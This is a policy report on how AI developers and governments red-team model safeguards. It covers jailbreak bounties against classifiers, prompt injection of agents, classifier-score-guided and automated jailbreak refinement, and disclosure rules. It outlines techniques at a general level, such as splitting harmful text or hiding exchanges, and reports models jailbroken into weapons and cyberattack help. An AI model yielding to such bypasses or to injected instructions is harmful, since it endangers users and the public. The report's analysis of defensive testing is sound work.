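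On 22 May the company moved its testers to an ongoing programme on the bounty platform HackerOne, starting with Claude Opus 4. Testers get free access to a model with the live classifiers and try to extract answers to eight harmful biology questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the top prize as $45,000, but the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists it as $35,000. More than 100 testers are active in an average month. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks through a public form.

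Anthropic can use these reports to retrain its classifiers. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took less than an hour. In practice, repairs have been slower. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days. By February 2026, it acknowledged that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped, though it had fixed all but the most recent.

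### The January 2026 version

Anthropic redesigned the system because testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier pair of classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Four of these were jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, because an answer can look harmless when read without the prompt. A tester still found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours.

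The version announced in January 2026 adds a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model produces this activity anyway. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the larger classifier make fewer of the same mistakes than two ordinary classifiers would, so together they catch more. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

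Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model, but one tester found a "high-risk vulnerability" after 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues use that term for an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions, so this one must have answered six or seven. Their paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The testers found one by that definition, since six of eight is a majority. Anthropic's claim that nobody did depends on a stricter definition, which requires an attack to answer all eight.

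| Round | Version | Testers | Hours | Top prize | Full success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | Over 3,000 | $15,000 | All ten questions at half detail | No universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 public challenge | Chemical-weapons version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 who passed the first question | About 3,700 | $20,000 | Detailed answers to all eight questions with one method | One universal jailbreak and one borderline |
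| May 2025 bounty | Unreleased version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Not given | $25,000 | One method that works across many weapons topics | Not given separately |
| Continuing programme, from May 2025 | Live classifiers on the most advanced model | More than 100 active a month | Not given | $35,000 or $45,000 | A new method that gives detailed answers across the biology questions | Jailbreaks found, but no total given |
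| Tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, reported January 2026 | Probe and classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 1,736 | $35,000 | All eight questions at half detail | No universal jailbreak, one high-risk weakness |

The bounty results alone are weak evidence that the new version is stronger than the original pair. Testers of the original pair found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of producing none. Better evidence comes from about 7,000 stored attacks, on which the combination of probe and classifier did substantially better than either alone, although those attacks weren't designed to beat the new system.

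### What "none found" means

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in 1,700 hours is e^(−1,700*r*). This falls to 5% when 1,700*r* is about 3, or *r* is about one per 570 hours. In general, the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* hours with no finds is 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The test can't rule out a rate as high as one universal jailbreak every 570 hours, though the true rate could be far lower. Those 570 hours equal about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or less than six hours each for 100 people. Testers found one high-risk weakness, and the same method gives an upper bound of about one per 360 hours for such weaknesses.

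These bounds apply to real attacks only if future attackers resemble the testers. The testers were probably more skilled than a lone novice, and they had practice questions with the marking criteria. A novice could therefore take much longer than 570 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

Other attackers may be much more capable than the bounty testers, who found no universal jailbreak in the version just before this one. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a fully automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Software can make attempts around the clock, so a limit based on hours of human work means little for an attacker who uses it.

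The same method also preserved much more of the model's ability than the jailbreak in Anthropic's virus trial. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the method evaded the deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time in tests with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5. The models lost less than 5% of their capability, so Anthropic can't count on successful jailbreaks to make the answers useless.

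The calculation also assumes that each hour of work is an independent attempt. But testers learn as they go, and the winners of the public challenge all needed at least 33 hours. A classifier would therefore face a much harder test from 34 people working 50 hours each than from 170 people working ten hours each, though both add up to 1,700 hours. Testers may also try many of the same ideas, in which case the later attempts add little evidence.

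### Who takes part and what they attack

Anthropic chose its 2024 testers partly for their experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". This is sensible when the work involves weapons questions, but it may exclude capable people who don't want to apply or who prefer to work anonymously. Everyone in the continuing programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so outsiders depend on the company to report what the testers found.

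The 2024 announcement covered cybersecurity as well as the four kinds of weapon, but the continuing programme covers only biology. The choice of questions matters even within one field. In 2024, over 30 reports had an answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest. If answers to the eight current questions are harder to extract than the ones a weapon builder needs, the results will make the classifiers look stronger than they are.

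A bounty also tests a classifier only where it is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for traffic from about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned them off also turned off logging. A dishonest contractor wouldn't have needed the kind of bypass that bounty testers spent weeks looking for. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

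### What the prizes pay

In 2025 Anthropic calculated that its top prize, then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took a skilled tester 50 hours. That figure includes only the winner's time. Across everyone who took part, the 2024 programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour.

As a rough estimate from the rule of three, testers find a universal jailbreak in the January version at most once every 570 hours. At that rate, a $35,000 prize is worth at most about $61 an hour on average, not counting smaller payments for partial success. The best testers can expect more, but they also risk spending weeks on the problem and earning nothing.

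As classifiers improve, each find takes testers longer, so Anthropic has to keep raising its prizes just to maintain the same hourly reward. It also competes for testers' time with OpenAI, which doubled its own biology prize to $50,000 in July 2026 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Criminal buyers may offer even more. Anthropic pays firms to watch for black-market sales, and said in 2025 that it might raise its prizes if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more than it was paying.

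The payment rules also affect what testers look for. In 2024 testers earned the full amount for an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to add more. Later rounds added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75%, and shifted money from narrower attacks towards universal ones. This should give Anthropic a better idea of how much a determined attacker could extract.

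### The cost to people with harmless questions

Anthropic made the classifiers usable mainly by reducing how often they block people. The 2024 prototype had a refusal rate of 44%. A redesigned version in early 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate, and the January 2026 version flagged 0.05% of traffic during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of 0.036% for the version immediately before it, so the newest one blocked slightly more. These rates also cover all traffic, most of which is unrelated to biology, so a virologist could be blocked much more often than the average user.

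Retraining classifiers to fix the weaknesses that testers find can cause more false alarms. In Anthropic's retraining experiment, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that adding more harmless training examples could reverse this. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers much more cautiously than Sonnet 4.5's, so Sonnet 4.5's low refusal rate didn't carry over to the newer model.

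### Whether the monitors notice the testers

Anthropic can calculate a detection rate for attacks in a bounty, which developers can't do for real misuse, because it knows who the attackers are and which of them succeeded. In 2025 it planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the testers' traffic to see how well they detected people getting past the live classifiers. The programme's stated aims still include testing the monitoring. Investigators could also study the successful attacks that the monitors missed.

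A detection rate measured this way would probably be higher than the rate for real attacks. A tester may trigger hundreds of blocks before finding a method that works, and those blocks are easy to notice. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak could succeed on the first attempt. Anthropic could make the test harder by giving the monitors only the successful conversations, mixed with ordinary ones about biology.

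Anthropic's accounts of the programme don't include a detection rate. In its February 2026 risk report, the company said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which searches conversations after they happen, because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". Four months later, it introduced its 30-day storage rule to support such monitoring. It also listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards.

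The two positions are compatible, because the February statement was about chemical and biological weapons, while the storage rule was also meant to catch hackers and stolen credentials. But customers who gave up zero data retention (ZDR) to allow monitoring have good reason to ask how many of the successful bounty testers that monitoring caught.

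## OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI also pays people to get past its protections against biological weapons. It has run this bounty in several forms since July 2025 but doesn't appear to have published any results. The testers can't publish their findings because they all sign non-disclosure agreements.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for other kinds of misuse, such as tricking an AI agent into leaking its user's data. The programme excludes most jailbreaks.

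### One prompt for every question

To win the biology bounty, a tester must write one prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a fixed set. The tester has to start from a "clean chat", so they can't use earlier messages to lead the model towards the subject.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts.

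Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes but required the prompt to work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means that a prompt fails if it sets off the automated checks, even if the model answers.

A criminal could succeed without meeting the prize's requirements. They could use a different prompt for each question, and they would still have all ten answers if they lost their account an hour later. The safeguards could therefore have serious weaknesses even if nobody claims the prize.

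For the April 2026 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set from ten questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The top prize stayed at $25,000. A prompt with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would clear all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time, so the new test was easier unless OpenAI chose harder questions. OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, though it could still make smaller awards for partial success.

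In July, OpenAI turned the contest into a standing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained eligible until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 was eligible after that. OpenAI said the programme would continue with later models. This was an improvement because OpenAI had accepted applications for the GPT-5 round for only three weeks, and someone who discovered a jailbreak between rounds had less reason to report it.

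OpenAI doesn't say in any of these announcements whether anyone had won before. There seems to be no public figure for the number of testers, their hours or what OpenAI paid them. The higher prize doesn't show how earlier bounties went, since OpenAI might have raised it because jailbreaks had become harder to find or because too few good testers were applying.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose July tests found no jailbreaks in Sol. A cyber jailbreak doesn't show whether Sol's biology safeguards held.

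### The public bounty for agents and abuse

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as ordinary security flaws. One of these is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent wrongly processes as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

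A prompt injection that hijacks an agent qualifies for a bounty if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, because an agent may behave differently each time. But attackers can make money from much less reliable methods. If an injection works one time in ten and reaches 10,000 agents, it will hijack about 1,000 of them.

OpenAI also accepts reports of agents performing prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or taking other actions that could plausibly cause material harm. Testers can report ways to extract the model's hidden reasoning, though these reports protect OpenAI's trade secrets more than they protect the public.

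The bounty also covers ways of evading account bans, which testers can now report for a possible reward. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had evaded a ban, but OpenAI didn't connect the bounty with that case.

Jailbreaks don't qualify if they only make the model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI sends biology jailbreaks to its private programme. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, so someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack isn't assured of a reward.

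Staff from the safety and security bounties sort the reports and can move them between the two programmes. The safety bounty covers ways to get around a ban, and the security bounty covers ways to access features or data without permission. The choice can affect what a tester earns. The security bounty pays up to $100,000, while the safety bounty, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, pays up to $7,500, and only for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently and suggest how to fix.

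Average payments for safety and security reports were much closer together. Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports in the programme's first few days, at an average of $500. Security reports had earned an average of about $591 over the previous three months. Two reports are too few to show what the safety programme normally pays.

### Google and Microsoft

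Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, mostly aims to protect users from attackers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a major product such as Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise this to $30,000.

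Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant paid between $250 and $30,000 after an increase in early 2025, as Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reported. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, which would exclude most people who jailbreak a model for their own use.

| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Jailbreaks | Top reward |
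|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | One prompt that gets answers to every biology question | Universal ones, with smaller awards for partial success | $50,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, ban evasion | Generally excluded | $7,500 |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks that change or steal users' data, and theft of models | Excluded | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
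| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Security flaws in Copilot | Normally unpaid if only the attacker is affected | $30,000 (2025) |

In 2024, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty because safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A year later, it was paying for biology jailbreaks. Google takes a view similar to OpenAI's earlier one and wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these reports record details, such as the model version, that Google's engineers need for long-term changes to training.

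Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixing jailbreaks need not take long, because some defences can learn to block a whole family of them from a few examples. Anthropic's retraining experiment supports this, although Anthropic's own repairs were slower in practice. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which engineers would most need to know.

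### What the confidentiality terms protect

OpenAI has good reasons to keep biology jailbreaks secret. If a tester posts a working prompt online, anyone can use it until OpenAI blocks it. The model's answers remain dangerous for much longer, because accurate instructions for making a pathogen are still accurate after the jailbreak is fixed, so it makes sense to keep those answers secret permanently.

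OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which could include the finding that a safeguard failed. Read literally, the terms prevent winners from saying that they won, and prevent testers whose reports OpenAI rejected from asking another expert whether the rejection was fair. OpenAI judges the reports itself and would prefer its safeguards to look strong. There is no evidence that it has judged anyone unfairly, but outsiders have no way to check, or to tell whether anyone won a given round.

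UK AISI and Anthropic have both announced successful universal jailbreaks, so OpenAI would have a fairly weak argument if it said that announcing a success would encourage attackers to look for the same weakness. OpenAI could fix the problem first and then publish figures like those from Anthropic's public challenge. Even Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives totals for one AI hacking event in Tokyo, where testers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000.

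Security researchers have long used time limits to balance these interests. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company, gives it a few months to fix the problem and then publishes. OpenAI's 2024 security rules followed this pattern and aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days. The biology bounty's published terms include no such target.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but to let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let testers warn governments. These terms would withhold most of what an attacker could use, and the public could still learn whether the safeguard had failed. If the set period ends before the company has fixed the flaw, even a general description might help someone rediscover the method.

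Both authors have an interest in the outcome, because they find jailbreaks themselves and FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and other developers. But Anthropic has already adopted a policy close to their proposal for handling cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has kept the strict NDA for its biology programme. Biology answers may be more dangerous, which is a reason to keep them secret, but it doesn't justify hiding how many times someone obtained them.

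Strict terms may also put off good testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some users of the forum Hacker News objected to OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 on similar grounds. We don't know how many capable testers stayed away, but any who did could still post their findings on social media.

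### Legal protection for uninvited testers

People who test a model's safeguards without an invitation usually break the developer's usage rules, so the company could close their accounts or take legal action, even if they meant to report what they found. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise good-faith testers a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans. It also argues that companies shouldn't have sole discretion over who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then had.

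Companies can object that someone planning an attack could also claim to be a researcher. An independent reviewer could check whether the person reported the flaw promptly and kept the answers private, but only after the person already had the answers. Approving testers in advance is therefore safer for weapons questions. A safe harbour that applies afterwards works better for problems such as bias or privacy leaks, where a dishonest tester gains much less.

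Companies have adopted parts of the idea. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. In January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, released standard legal terms that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the terms build partly on a US Justice Department policy for security researchers.

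These terms help only people who test systems whose owners have adopted them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

### When one weakness affects several companies

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a wider reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes their three recommendations: a standard form for reporting flaws, safe harbours for testers, and a centre to coordinate disclosure across the industry. Ruth Appel, a lead author, explained that a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar training data or design.

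Companies also build products on each other's models. Microsoft tells testers who find a weakness in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, even though the weakness may affect Microsoft's own customers.

A company's bounty covers only its own systems, even when other companies' models have the same weakness. OpenAI can authorize attacks on its own systems but not on Google's, and it has little commercial reason to pay for repairs to a competitor's model.

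If a tester wins OpenAI's $50,000 and then finds that the same prompt works on Claude and Gemini, OpenAI's NDA doesn't clearly allow them to tell anyone else. If it did, they could report the prompt to Anthropic through its public form for universal jailbreaks, but to Google only through its feedback buttons. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

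xAI may have neglected the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later, but they don't show that this was xAI's reason.

OpenAI could share the winning prompt itself with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, and the Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that they had shared collections of jailbreaks. The Forum didn't say how many jailbreaks its members had shared or whether any came from bounties, and it was only planning to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

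Longpre and others have since built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a person fill in one report, with six required questions, and choose which organisations receive it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but when the demonstration version opened in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

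Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with an independent body that would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company at once and let the finder publish after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. The new body would hold working jailbreaks from many companies, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

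An independent body might also receive more reports than it could check. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting some reports to its bounty for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). An independent body could use software to test whether a submitted prompt gets past a model's safeguards, but it would still need biologists to judge whether the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

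## Government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Government testers can see more of a model than bounty hunters, who mostly attack it from the outside, as a criminal would have to. A developer may give the testers access to an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and show them how its classifiers score each message. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both do this work under voluntary agreements with companies.

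In 2025 the US and UK testing bodies found serious weaknesses in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies described what they had fixed. The public has learned much less about American tests since June 2026, when Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the US body, to stop publishing its evaluations.

### What a government test involves

A test can start weeks or months before release, while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers may also attack versions with all safeguards on.

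Testers can use an unprotected model to learn what someone could do if every safeguard failed or the model were stolen, and a protected one to learn how hard it is to make the safeguards fail. Suppose an unprotected model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, and the protected version answers none. The model is dangerous, and its safeguards work against questions asked directly. Testers would still have to attack the protected version to find out whether an expert would need ten minutes or ten weeks to defeat the safeguards.

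Weak safeguards matter little on a model that can't help with anything dangerous, so a developer needs the results of both safeguard and capability tests to judge the risk. Safeguard results can go out of date within days if the company retrains a classifier after a bad test. Retraining the classifier doesn't change the underlying model's abilities, but users may later find ways to get more out of the model than the testers did, which would make the capability results out of date too.

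Governments can add knowledge that private testers don't have. For example, a government weapons scientist might know from secret research whether a model's answer would work. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

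The testers report what they find to the developer in private. If there is time, the developer makes repairs and the testers try again.

### The tests of OpenAI's products

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI examined ChatGPT agent, which can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July.

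CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The team needed experts in both ordinary computer security and AI to find this attack, and it used ChatGPT agent to help with the search.

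Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but the flaws still reached customers. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

The second project dealt with biological weapons. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided unreleased safeguards, unprotected models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. To speed up the work, it turned off account bans and let the testers disable some safeguards so they could attack others separately.

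Teams from OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or the way it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers. UK AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A better classifier may not help with such faults, because the material might never reach the classifier.

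According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had been "substantially strengthened". Towards the end of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This is plausible for someone working from one account, but less so for a group that spreads its attempts over hundreds of accounts.

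### The tests of Claude's classifiers

Anthropic's own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), was published the same day. It describes about a year of work in which both bodies tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. They tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found further weaknesses afterwards.

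Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each better-protected version. Anthropic also shared its safeguard designs, their known weaknesses and the exact requests it prohibited.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. If a rewording lowers a prompt's danger score from 0.95 to 0.80, the tester knows the change helped, even if the classifier still blocks the prompt. An outsider would see two identical refusals. This access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the tests don't directly show how long an ordinary attacker would need to find them.

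Some prompts misled early classifiers with false statements about the conversation, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Others disguised harmful text or split it into pieces that looked harmless, which led Anthropic to improve its detection. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic didn't describe the new structure, so it is unclear how much of it remains in the classifiers announced in January 2026.

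The government teams also built software that refined attacks automatically, and it turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

| | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's biology safeguards | Claude's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI | UK AISI | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Special access | Early access to the product | Unprotected models, unreleased safeguards and monitors' reasoning | Models with every level of protection, unreleased safeguards and classifier scores |
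| Weaknesses reported | Two flaws that allowed a takeover when combined with a hijacking attack | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks | Several kinds, including universal jailbreaks |
| Speed of repair | One business day | Not given | Not given |
| Changes | Both flaws fixed | Changes to software, enforcement and classifiers | Patches, better detection and a new structure |

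These are the best public accounts of government testing, but the companies wrote them. UK AISI's short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirmed the work and referred readers to the two companies for details. NIST did much the same, and credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that the tests took place and led to repairs, but less basis for judging how strong the repaired safeguards were.

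### How long experts need

UK AISI has published a more direct measure, the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

The increase to seven hours is a large improvement in half a year, though seven hours is still less than a day's work for one expert. The comparison also covers only two models, and UK AISI found that protection varied a lot between developers and types of request, so the increase doesn't describe the industry as a whole.

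An attacker without UK AISI's skills or access would probably take longer. But as with Anthropic's bounties, hours of human work are a poor measure of how long an attacker would need with automated tools or somebody else's jailbreak. The measure is most useful for comparing models that similar teams attack with similar access and tools.

### From two companies to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after public release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025. It kept testing models, although many had expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up AI development.

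On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If it did them all after August 2024, it averaged about two a month. CAISI didn't say how many of the evaluations revealed a serious problem or led a company to change its plans.

A spokesperson told Axios that the earlier agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

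CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who used to work at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### The June 2026 order and the halt to publication

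President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead a new testing process under the order and consult the commerce secretary through NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

The agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum period for this access. Those partners may get a model before the public does, so the government may see it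 more than 30 days before its general release.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's story.

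The reports also described a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Others wanted traditional national security agencies to take the lead, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. These agencies have more experience with secret intelligence and cyberattacks, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that one of them, CISA, had lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under Trump.

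The White House said on 3 August that the testing framework was complete. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that it covers hacking ability. The framework therefore doesn't replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical dangers. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document or the measures it would use, and gave no starting date. The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

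The pause at CAISI lasted well beyond the completion of the framework. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in early November, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI.

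CAISI still publishes some guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Guidance like this can help other testers do better work, but it doesn't include test results for particular models.

### What follows from a bad result

No public rule requires a developer to delay or change a model that does badly in a government test. The June order's threshold determines which models the government asks to examine, and the order rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence. The government can still act under other powers, as it did when it used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 that month, but neither companies nor the public can know in advance what test result would lead it to do so.

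The companies can also decline to take part. CAISI's responsibilities, including its agreements with developers, aren't written into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A future administration could drop them, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could stop cooperating. But so far five leading developers have signed up, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the same week as the June order. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

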